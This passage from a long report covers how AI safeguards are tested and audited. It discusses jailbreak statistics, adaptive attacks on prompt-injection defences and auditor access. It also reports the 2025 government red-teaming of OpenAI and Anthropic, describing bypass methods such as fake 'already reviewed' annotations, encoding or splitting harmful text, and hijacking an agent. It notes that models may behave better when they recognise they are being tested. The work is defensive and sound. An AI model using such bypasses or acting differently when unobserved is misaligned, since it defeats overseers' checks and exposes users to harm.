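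The argument has some force. A person who makes a degrading picture of a colleague has done something wrong, even if the tool allowed it. The Centre for Information Resilience found that prolific posters posted a substantial proportion of the abuse it collected on 7 January, and it identified full or partial location data for 20 of the worst repeat offenders. Acting against a fairly small number of people might therefore prevent a lot of harm.

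The Office rejected the argument as a defence for the companies. The companies had built and hosted the tool, offered it to the public as part of a business, and collected the photographs that Grok altered. The Office recognised that verifying everyone's consent might be impractical, but said that the companies had created this difficulty and should therefore have prevented the images by other means. Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?* takes the decision as a sign that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

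Users and companies can both be responsible. Dufresne supported criminal penalties for users but noted that they come after the harm. Penalties also can't show whether a safeguard works. X says it took action against 780,000 accounts in one month of 2026, according to Digital Trends. That figure measures the company's activity, and it could rise because enforcement improved or because abuse increased.

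### What the companies refused and accepted

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recommended that X and xAI suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that its safeguards were sufficient. The companies refused, saying their existing measures made a suspension unnecessary. xAI said it had improved the detection of minors and of requests to alter clothing, and had further restricted what non-paying users could generate. Commissioner Dufresne had no power to order a suspension and would have had to go to court to seek one.

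The companies accepted the other recommendations:

- a yearly audit by a qualified independent third party, covering all three versions of Grok and including statistics on how well the safeguards work, until the problem is fully resolved;
- proof within six months that they regularly look for deepfakes that get past the safeguards, and not only after an incident;
- a formal process within six months for anticipating privacy problems with new products;
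- a progress report within three months on clearer warnings to users and better assessments before release.

The promised quarterly reports could answer the question that X's claim of a halving left open, if they include totals and the company's counting method.

Neither the companies nor the Office appears to have published an audit or a quarterly report since June. The companies may still be keeping their promise, because they agreed to send the reports to the Office, not the public. The Office set no date for the first yearly audit, which could arrive as late as June 2027, about 17 months after the first patches.

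Regulators elsewhere have not yet reached decisions. In October, Ofcom, the British media regulator, said that it had used its formal powers to gather extensive evidence about X and would decide whether the company had complied with the law. The European Commission opened an investigation in January and had not announced a decision by early December, according to Vergnolle.

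## How can a test show that a safeguard works?

A test can show that people with known skills, tools and time failed to get past one version of a safeguard. If the test requests resemble what users send, the test can also put an upper limit on how often the safeguard fails. It cannot show that no bypass exists, so a developer who claims a product is safe also needs an argument linking the test results to the harm people fear.

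### Setting up the test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) lists five steps for developers: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they are sufficient, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim.

Stating the requirement before testing keeps a developer from choosing a claim afterwards to fit the results. The institute also recommends naming the people the safeguards are meant to stop. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) names a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A safeguard that stops this person may not stop a trained chemist or a government.

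A vague requirement can also let harmless requests into the test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about politics was clearly against OpenAI's rules to answer. A model that answers harmless requests gets a bad score despite doing nothing wrong.

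A description of the safeguards should identify the exact model, filters, settings and hidden instructions being tested, so that nobody applies the results to a different version. For example, the institute took six hours to develop a universal bypass for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. The six-hour result therefore applies to the earlier safeguards and can't show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

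The institute suggests gathering evidence from a combination of fixed question sets, automated attacks and human testers, and having third parties either run the tests or assess the developer's results. This makes it harder for a developer to rely only on the test its product passes most easily.

The same test should include harmless requests and count wrongful refusals, so that a filter can't get a perfect score by blocking everything. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* also describes a test that is close to live use. Before releasing the model, OpenAI took conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and labelled the replies automatically. Tests like this suit ordinary use, but they are a poor measure of how a safeguard handles determined attackers, who are rare in such samples and would change their approach after a refusal.

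Developers should retest after every change, because a new model or a looser filter can reopen an old gap. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested old bypasses and ran new rounds of automated attacks. The new attacks are necessary because a developer may have fixed only the bypasses it knew about. Regular retesting also matters when the product stays the same, because attackers keep developing new methods.

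### What a test with no failures allows

As the first section explained, a safeguard that survives 1,000 independent attempts could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000), or 0.299%. Some researchers use a stricter two-sided calculation, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 and gives 0.37%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) uses the two-sided calculation to show how little very small samples prove. Six successes out of six are just enough to establish that the true success rate is above one half, and five out of five are too few.

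A failure rate of 0.3% sounds low, but someone who makes 500 independent attempts at that rate has a good chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.003)^500 ≈ 78%

If each attempt has a 0.3% chance of getting past the safeguard, the chance that at least one succeeds passes 50% after 231 attempts. The true rate may be much lower, since 0.3% is only the highest rate that the test doesn't rule out. But a developer who wanted to show, with the same confidence, that there is less than a 1% chance of any success in 500 attempts would need about 150,000 test attempts in which the safeguard never failed.

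These calculations assume that whoever grades the answers makes no mistakes. Usually another AI model does the grading. If it recognises only 60% of harmful answers, 1,000 attempts with no recorded failure leave a true rate of up to 0.5% possible. Graders can also mark harmless answers as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = (*h* × *p*) + (*w* × (1 − *p*))

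where *p* is the true rate of harmful answers, *h* is the share of them that the grader recognises, and *w* is the share of harmless answers it wrongly marks as harmful. Suppose *p* is 0.1%, *h* is 90% and *w* is 1%. The measured rate is then about 1.1%, eleven times the true one.

A grader may also make different mistakes with different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each system's answers. It marks 60% of the first system's answers as harmful but only 46% of the second's, because its errors on the first are mostly false alarms. A developer can reduce this problem by having people check a sample of the grades for each model. OpenAI investigated one of GPT-5.5's scores and found that the apparent failures came from requests to translate forbidden text, and its rules allow such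 translations.

Other details of the test procedure can change a score. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) standardises the whole process, from running the model to grading and reporting, because earlier methods made it hard to tell whether a difference in scores came from a weaker system or from a difference in how the test was run.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Two safeguards that each fail on 0.3% of attempts can differ in how well they withstand repeated attempts. One might give every request a 0.3% chance of getting through each time it is sent, while the other always lets through the same three requests in every thousand and blocks the rest. Someone who picks a request at random and sends it 500 times has a 78% chance of getting past the first safeguard at least once, but only a 0.3% chance of getting past the second.

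The second safeguard is better against a person who keeps repeating one request, but it becomes much worse once somebody finds a request that always works and shares it. Real attackers also learn from refusals, which raises their chances of success. Account bans and quick repairs lower those chances, because they can end a series of attempts before it succeeds. The 78% figure could therefore be too high or too low for a real attacker.

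Real models fall somewhere between the two imaginary safeguards. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, sampled many answers to the same request and found that some requests which usually led to a refusal occasionally produced useful instructions. If *n* requests have chances *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

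1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Much of the total risk often comes from a few requests that are unusually likely to make the safeguard fail. So a test of 1,000 requests may include none of the worst ones that would appear among 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tried to predict those worst cases from a small test. They measured how the chance of a harmful answer rises from the most dangerous 1% of requests to the most dangerous 0.1%, and extended the trend to the most dangerous 0.001%. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also tried a harder task, forecasting the risk from the single most dangerous request. Across all their tests of this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third of all forecasts were too low.

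A factor of ten is a wide margin, but the forecast is more informative than a count of zero failures. It assumes that live requests resemble the test requests and that attackers do not adapt, so it suits ordinary traffic better than a determined attack. The experiments used Claude models from 2024, so a developer would need to check that the forecast still works on current models.

Attackers can try again, so testers who report an attack success rate should also state how many attempts they made per request. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise an earlier comparison in which one bypass method scored 89% and another scored 31%. The first method counted as successful if any of 392 answers was harmful, while the second got only one final answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the scores don't show which method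 is better.

### Fixed questions and adaptive attackers

Fixed question sets are easy to run, and developers can use them to compare versions of a product. But a developer can improve its score by training on the questions or similar ones, and attackers can try attacks that the questions don't cover.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences. Some are meant to stop bypasses by the user, and others to stop prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make the model act against its user. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One defence based on circuit breaking, the training method described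 in the previous section on removing capabilities, failed on every request in the test.

The table compares the two kinds of test on defences against prompt injection. The last two rows come from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) and *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026).

| Defence | Attack success, fixed attacks | Attack success, adaptive attacks |
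|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which make the user's task clearer to the model | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist | 2% | 96% |
| Seven defences on one small model, average of the highest rate for each | 21.7% | 41.8% |
| A layered defence | 6% | Modestly higher |

Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attackers. They did not limit computing power, and they let some of the automated attacks see a filter's confidence score, which a product's users normally can't. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial product combines several and can ban accounts. Their results show that a good score on fixed attacks is poor evidence of protection, but not that every product is as weak as the tested defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

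Later studies found both large and small losses of protection. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two defences against bypasses, using two automated attackers that adapted their attempts. The first attacker succeeded 98% of the time with no defence and at least 93% of the time with either defence. The second attacker's success rate fell from 50% to 39.9% with one defence and 35.2% with the other. The guard for AI agents in *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) remained more effective. Researchers adapted their attacks to the final guard and compared the results with attacks on an unguarded agent. The success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy but only from 53.3% to 43.3% for the hardest category, a difference that a single average would have hidden.

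*Composable Trust for Language Models* separates what researchers can prove from what they can only test. Its layered defence includes a rule about who may authorise an action, and the researchers proved that untrusted text cannot override this rule. Adaptive attackers tried 12 times and failed each time. By the same calculation as before, 12 failed attacks alone would still allow a success rate of up to 22%, so confidence in the rule has to come from the proof. Attackers could still sometimes change the task or the format of the answer, for instance by getting a translation. The approach resembles the simple, checkable guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. It works for permissions, but nobody has a comparable proof that an answer contains no harmful knowledge.

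The results of adaptive tests also depend on the tester. MetaSecAlign failed against 96% of the attacks by Nasr and colleagues, while *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reports a failure rate of no more than 50% for the same defence. Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap, but a weaker attacker would also produce a lower failure rate. People still find weaknesses that programs miss. In a subset of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in a contest with more than 500 entrants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

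Testers therefore need time as well as skill, and they don't always get enough. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A voluntary standard for evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio was measuring the model's abilities, but having too little time would be at least as serious for people searching for a bypass.

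### From test results to an argument about harm

Suppose skilled testers need 40 hours to get past a safeguard. Whether that is enough depends on what a misuser could do afterwards and how long they would keep trying. A safety case has to address both questions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes an inability case, the argument that the model can't do anything dangerous enough, from a control case, the argument that the safeguards contain a dangerous ability.

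Clymer and colleagues, who include staff of the AI Security Institute, wrote a control case for an imaginary developer. Its main claim is that the protected assistant adds no more than a chosen amount of expected harm. The argument has three main premises:

- The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one specified route to harm.
- If the developer keeps the safeguards in place and follows its procedures, that route stays below the limit.
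- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the work goes into supporting the second premise. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain as they spend more time trying to get past the safeguards. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give. When a tester's account would have been banned, the developer leaves it open and adds the delay a ban would have caused to the tester's recorded time. A separate team estimates this delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

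The result is *E*(*r*), the total time someone needs to get past the safeguards for *r* requests. If a novice could usefully make *Q* requests a day with an unprotected assistant, *r* requests would take *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards, the same progress takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. The developer then estimates the expected yearly harm:

*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts per year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone succeeds after spending time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. The developer calculates this for a world with the protected assistant and for a world without any assistant, and the difference is the harm the assistant adds.

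In an invented example, 100 people a year start a harmful project, and anyone who completes it has a 10% chance of success. With an assistant that has no safeguards, the project takes 20 days and 25 people persist that long, which gives 2.5 successes a year on average. Getting past safeguards takes another 60 days, and two people persist for all 80, which gives 0.2 successes. Without an assistant, the project takes 100 days and one person persists, which gives 0.1. The assistant therefore adds 2.4 successes a year without safeguards and 0.1 with them.

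Suppose the testers were less skilled than the developer believed, and the safeguards delay an attacker by only 20 days. If ten people persist for 40 days, the assistant adds 0.9 successes a year, nine times the original estimate. A universal bypass makes the estimate especially fragile because the attacker has to find it only once. The institute needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5, which would add less than a day to a project that lasts weeks. A novice would probably need longer, unless somebody had already shared the bypass.

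Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer keep testing after release and watch for bypasses that people share or sell. If the developer predicts from these tests that the risk will exceed the limit, it has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In their simulation, a universal bypass appears suddenly and the risk passes the limit three months later, so a one-month deadline is short enough. They chose both the deadline and the simulation's settings for illustration.

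The rule would not work when someone can do significant harm with a few requests. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make in such cases, and they leave the problem open. A person can make a sexualised picture of a colleague with a single request, so the safeguards on Grok's image tool would need a different argument, based mainly on how often such requests succeed.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They admit that some of its assumptions are false, but say a developer can choose values that overstate the risk. That helps, though they warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of attempts, while a capable assistant might encourage more people to try. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* (AI Security Institute, 2025) presents the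 approach as one option among several. The approach's main advantage is that the developer has to say in advance what level of measured protection would be too low.

### What an outsider could not check

An outsider could follow the reasoning in a published safety case and repeat its calculations. Checking the facts behind it would be much harder. In the example, the only evidence for several premises is "expert assessment".

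| Premise | Evidence in the example | What published material would let an outsider check |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities | The reasoning, but not the detailed results if they are too dangerous to publish |
| The test requests represent what a misuser would ask | Expert assessment | Very little if the requests stay secret |
| The testers are more capable than novices and try hard | Hiring by skill, large rewards, no shares in the company | The stated policy, but not the contracts or the effort made |
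| The tested safeguards are no stronger than the live ones | The developer's account of the differences | Very little without access to both systems |
| The calculation does not understate the risk | Expert assessment | The formula, and the estimates if the developer publishes them |
| The developer will respond within a month and keep the safeguards in place | Written procedures and commitments | The promise, and any past cases that became public |

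Outsiders can test a public product themselves, and if they bypass its safeguards, they may disprove the developer's estimate of how much effort that takes. They learn much less from a failed attempt, because they don't know how their skill compares with that of the developer's testers.

The example also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. In May 2025 Clymer and colleagues partly justified this by saying that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. That defence is weaker now. NPR quotes Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as warning that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for a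 long-term goal. Both may be right, but a model could refuse more often when it recognises a test without having a long-term goal. If a model did this, the developer would overestimate the effort a misuser needs, and an outsider could not tell from the published case.

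## What do sandboxes, source code and model weights let outsiders verify?

No single kind of access is enough to verify a claim such as "our filter blocks 99% of requests for help with biological weapons". An outsider with an ordinary account can disprove the claim but not prove it. With the source code, they can check whether every request goes through the filter. With the weights and a version of the model that has no safeguards, they can test how well the filter works, and with the developer's records, they can see how the developer arrived at the 99%. Even with all of this, they would still need to confirm that the product they examined is the one the public uses.

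### Testing from outside

Suppose an outsider writes 1,000 requests of this kind, sends them to the product and gets 25 harmful answers. If the product stopped 99% of such requests, and its failures were independent, the test would produce 25 or more harmful answers less than once in ten thousand tries. The claim is almost certainly false for these requests. The model may have refused some of the other requests by itself, but that does not support the developer's claim, because the filter still let all 25 harmful answers through.

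The developer may reply that the requests were not typical. "Requests for help with biological weapons" could mean plain questions or questions an expert has spent a week disguising. A filter might block 99% of the plain ones and far fewer of the disguised ones. Nobody can settle that dispute unless the developer publishes the requests behind its figure or describes them well enough for someone else to write similar ones.

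A good result is harder to interpret. Suppose the product gives harmful answers to only ten of 1,000 requests, so it stopped 99% of them. If the model would have refused 900 without any filter, the filter made a difference only to the other 100. It missed ten of those, so its success rate on them was 90%. The outsider can't tell from the result how many requests the model would have refused on its own.

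Sending more requests reduces statistical uncertainty, but nobody can send every possible request. Casper and colleagues write that a finite number of requests cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions, for example that the test requests are a random sample of those the system receives in real use.

The tested version may also differ from the released one, because developers often give testers a model shortly before release, while still changing it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a model can change so much in the last 20 business days before release that the test no longer represents what the public gets. Shorter tests reduce this problem but find fewer flaws. The outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Testers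 can wait for the public version, but by then any harm has already begun, and limits on requests per account may leave them with too little data.

Testers also can't tell whether the developer treats them like other users. A developer who knows which accounts belong to testers could apply stricter settings to them, and one who knows the test questions could train the product on those questions. Testers can open accounts under other names and compare the results, which would expose special treatment of their accounts but wouldn't show whether the product had been trained on the test questions.

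### What source code shows

Ordinary software surrounds the model. It receives the request, sends it to the filters, passes it to the model and returns the answer. Someone who can read this software's source code can trace the path of a request and find things that thousands of test requests might miss:

- **Filters and their order.** The code shows whether a filter checks the request, the answer or both, and whether it runs before the user sees anything.
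- **Exceptions.** A developer may exempt certain customers, file types or older versions of the product. A filter that catches 99% of the harmful requests it checks, but checks only 80% of them, stops about 79% overall.
- **Errors and delays.** If the filter crashes or takes too long, the software may block the request or let it through.
- **Logging.** If the software doesn't record blocked and allowed requests, the developer has no way to calculate the filter's success rate in live use.

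In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute found several ways harmful material could enter or leave OpenAI's products without triggering moderation, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI had configured the products in a way that let this material bypass the filter, so a more accurate filter would not have helped. The institute found these gaps by testing complete products, but reading the code and settings would be a better way to find out whether others remained.

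The code does not show how accurate the filter is, because that depends on the filter's weights. The instruction that runs the filter looks the same whether the filter catches 99% of harmful requests or 9%. Similarly, two main models of the same design can run on identical code, and one may refuse a request that the other answers.

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues, who quote the claim, call it unsubstantiated. The claim is reasonable for accuracy, which an auditor cannot judge by reading code. But an auditor could send requests for months without triggering a rarely used exception.

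The live product may also not match the code an auditor reads. Developers often keep thresholds and exemptions in separate settings, which staff can change in minutes without editing the code. An auditor would need the settings, a history of changes to them, and a way to check what is running on the live servers.

On a more practical level, Casper and colleagues stress that having the code can save auditors time. Developers can spend weeks or months finding the right settings for retraining a model, and auditors who want to retrain it as part of a test can reuse that work.

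### What unguarded versions, filter scores and weights add

To measure the filter alone, an outsider needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Some developers keep a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. Suppose this version answers all 1,000 requests with the filter off, and the filter blocks 900 of them when it is on. The filter's success rate is then 90%, plus or minus about two percentage points. The claim of 99% is false for these requests, even though the complete product stopped 99% of them.

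Charnock and colleagues still classify this as black-box access, because the tester only sends inputs and reads outputs. The term covers both access through an ordinary account and access to a version with every safeguard switched off. Readers of "black-box" test results need to know which versions the testers had.

Outsiders can also test a version without safeguards to judge how much the missed requests matter. Letting through 1% of requests does little harm if the model gives poor advice about weapons even without safeguards, but if its advice would satisfy an expert, even one detailed answer may do unacceptable harm.

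Grey-box access gives an outsider a limited view of a system's internals, such as the score a filter gives each request. Suppose two filters block everything scoring above 0.5, and each blocks 99% of harmful requests in a simple test. The first scores nearly all the harmful requests above 0.9, which leaves a comfortable margin. The second scores a third of them between 0.5 and 0.6, so small changes in wording might get many of them past it. An outsider who saw only which requests the filters blocked would think them equally good.

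With scores for harmless requests as well as harmful ones, an outsider can calculate the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests wrongly blocked at any threshold. This would reveal whether a developer had caught 99% of harmful requests in testing by using a threshold too strict for a real product.

Another kind of grey-box access shows the probability that the model gives to each possible next word. If the model begins to comply with a request once in 10,000 tries, a tester can see this from the probabilities without generating tens of thousands of answers. Charnock and colleagues expect such access to make estimates of a model's behaviour more accurate.

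White-box access lets testers search for failures systematically. With the filter's weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would lower the filter's score most, instead of trying changes one by one. Casper and colleagues note that this is harder with text than with images, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount the way a pixel can. Still, researchers have found some of the most effective attacks on closed commercial models by first calculating them on an open-weight model.

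Testers can also alter a model's internal activity directly, which is called a latent-space attack. Some failures are easier to find this way than by searching for prompts that trigger them. Surviving such an attack is a reason to expect that a safeguard will survive ordinary ones, but most of the evidence for this comes from image-recognition systems, and Casper and colleagues describe the method as an active area of research. White-box access also lets testers retrain the model to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

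Weights could eventually provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. A tester who can only query the model can collect examples and look for a pattern. A tester with the weights can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between liberal and conservative users. If no classifier can distinguish the two groups from that activity, the tester has stronger evidence that the model isn't tailoring its answers.

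White-box access makes auditors much better at finding failures, but it doesn't let them prove that they have found them all. For the weapons filter, that proof would require understanding how it processes every kind of harmful request, and nobody can yet analyse large models that thoroughly.

### Where the 99% came from

Only the developer's records can show how it arrived at its figure. Charnock and colleagues sort such information into three levels of disclosure. At the minimal level, the developer lists its safeguards and makes general statements about its internal tests. For example, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. Substantial disclosure includes thresholds, filter design, sample sizes and margins of error. Comprehensive disclosure adds full test reports, transcripts and the harmful requests the developer used.

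For the weapons claim, the sample size shows how precise the 99% is. Only the full reports would show whether the developer had run the test five times and published the best result, or had left out a language in which the filter did badly. Logs from live use would show how often the filter blocks requests, but not how many harmful ones it misses, because a harmful request that no safeguard recognised looks like any other in the log. To estimate the misses, an auditor would have to have people check a random sample of allowed requests.

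| Access | What an outsider can check about the claim | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Whether the whole product fails on more than 1% of the test requests | Whether the filter or the model stopped the others |
| Helpful-only version, with the filter on and off | The filter's own success rate on the test requests | How close the filter came to missing the requests it blocked |
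| Filter scores | The margin, and wrongful blocks at each threshold | Failures on requests that no tester thought of |
| Weights | Failures that a calculated search can find | Whether others remain |
| Source code and settings | Whether every request reaches the filter, and what the product logs | How accurate the filter is |
| Test reports and logs | What the developer counted, and how often the filter acts in live use | Harmful requests that nobody noticed |

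Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. AL1, the lowest, is black-box access with minimal information, which they think may be enough for a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than its predecessor. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, and might suit a test on which the decision to release a model depends. Outsiders would learn the filter's threshold at AL2, but could examine the filter separately from the model only at AL3.

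Outsiders with any of these kinds of access still have to consider whether the developer is deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, based partly on how much auditors take on trust. They describe the lowest level as the best of current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

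The difficulty arises, for example, when an auditor tries to check that the live version is the one it tested. The auditor can calculate a fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that would change if any weight did. The developer can report the same fingerprint from its live servers a month later, but the auditor has to trust that report. Brundage and colleagues also propose attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when they no longer hold. A finding about the weapons filter could lapse whenever the developer retrained the filter or changed its threshold.

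### The joint government tests of 2025

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute had tested their safeguards. The work was voluntary, and both companies gave the government testers much more than the black-box access an ordinary account provides.

The UK institute began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI gave it:

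- unreleased prototypes of the safeguards;
- helpful-only versions of the models;
- the company's internal policy on biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse;
- tests with chosen safeguards, including account bans, switched off.

The two teams met about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. This produced more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, some by changing how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining its classifiers. The institute also found universal bypasses of the monitoring system, by hand and with automated attacks, and OpenAI used the bypasses to measure and improve the system.

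CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites on the user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. At first its team believed that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

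Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. Testers could use models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, and practise on the easier ones first. They could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Anthropic also explained the safeguards' design to them, listed known weaknesses and specified which requests it prohibited.

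The government testers found that they could bypass an early classifier entirely by adding certain false annotations, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the material. They also got past classifiers by encoding harmful text or breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, and they built a program that turned a weak bypass into a universal one. Anthropic patched the annotation flaw and improved its detection of encoded text. For one universal bypass, it redesigned the safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that attack without fixing the underlying weakness.

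OpenAI says the deeper access helped the UK institute find certain failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover, but it doesn't say which. The bypasses of the monitoring system are the most likely candidates, because the testers could read the monitors' reasoning and did not lose their accounts after each failed attempt. The configuration gaps probably depended less on special access, since the testers found them by testing complete products. CAISI attacked the released version of ChatGPT Agent, although early access had helped its team understand the design. Anthropic says its documents and scores helped testers choose promising targets instead of "searching blindly".

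This kind of access makes a safeguard look weaker than it is against an ordinary attacker. It still helps testers find flaws before someone else does, but a developer cannot estimate how long a criminal would need from how long a privileged tester took. OpenAI argues that its account bans would add protection, because by the end of the testing, developing a universal bypass set off so many alarms that the company would probably have banned a real attacker. This is plausible, but it is inferred from the number of alarms, since bans were off during the tests. An attacker who spread the attempts over many accounts might last longer.

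The details of the flaws and repairs come from the companies. The AI Security Institute's short statement *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the UK testers had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details. NIST, the US standards agency, says CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. OpenAI also reports that, in the UK institute's view, OpenAI's safeguards became substantially stronger. The tests are good evidence that deep access helps outsiders find flaws, but they are poor evidence for any figure like 99%, because neither company gives failure rates from before and after the repairs.

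### Giving access without giving away copies

Developers have reason to be careful about granting such access. An auditor could leak trade secrets or a list of working bypasses, and one who works for several companies might carry knowledge between them. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Developers can still grant access, because auditors can study a model without taking a copy.

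In hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and auditors test it remotely. Casper and colleagues use "de facto white-box access" to mean that auditors can run any test they like but cannot copy the weights. Part of this already exists commercially. For example, OpenAI let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without giving them its weights.

It is hard to decide which results are safe to send back. A small selection of the weights would reveal little, but some calculated values could let an auditor reconstruct many of the weights. Even the probabilities a model assigns to output words can reveal details of its size and design. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a test and having someone rule on the objection. That person should be independent, or the developer could block any test likely to embarrass it.

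Auditors could instead develop their tests on a mock version of the model that they can fully access, then submit the tests to be run on the real one. This limits what they see of the real model and requires them to trust whoever runs the tests.

Auditors who need unrestricted white-box access can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Embedded assessors would also have to work there some of the time. Other industries have long hosted such visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities. Developers can screen and escort visitors, record what they open and limit their access to what their role requires. Casper and colleagues doubt whether companies could enforce the rules on auditors as effectively as on their own employees without outside legal backing. But employees may be more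 likely than auditors to pass on know-how, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

Secure hardware could reduce how much the developer and the auditor need to trust each other. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that protects its contents even from the machine's owner. The developer could load the weapons filter into it, and the auditor could load 1,000 secret requests. Each would see only the agreed result, so the auditor couldn't copy the filter and the developer couldn't prepare for the requests. Many enclaves can also produce a signed statement of which program they are running. If the live product ran in enclaves too, auditors could use these statements to check that it matched the version they had tested.

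A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret data that went into it. The developer would publish a fingerprint of its filter and then prove that the filter with this fingerprint blocked 990 of the auditor's 1,000 requests. The auditor would not have to trust the developer's computers. A proof about the filter would be easier to produce than one about the much larger model it guards.

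Charnock and colleagues think both technologies need to handle large computations more efficiently and become easier to operate before developers can rely on them at scale. For example, current enclave systems require all parties to be online at the same time.

| Method | Main cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Building the interface, and staff to supervise it | In use for some tests; full white-box versions are still a research problem |
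| Secure room | Travel, screening and supervision | Routine in other industries; AI has no widespread norms for it |
| Secure enclave | Special hardware and more complicated operation | Usable for smaller tasks; not yet practical for the largest |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Much more computation than the test itself | Research stage for large models |

Secure hardware and proofs protect the measurement, but neither helps decide whether the 1,000 requests were the right ones. A developer could prove that its filter blocks 99% of easy questions without testing harder ones, so someone who understands biological weapons still has to write or approve the test.

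### Test environments that did not hold

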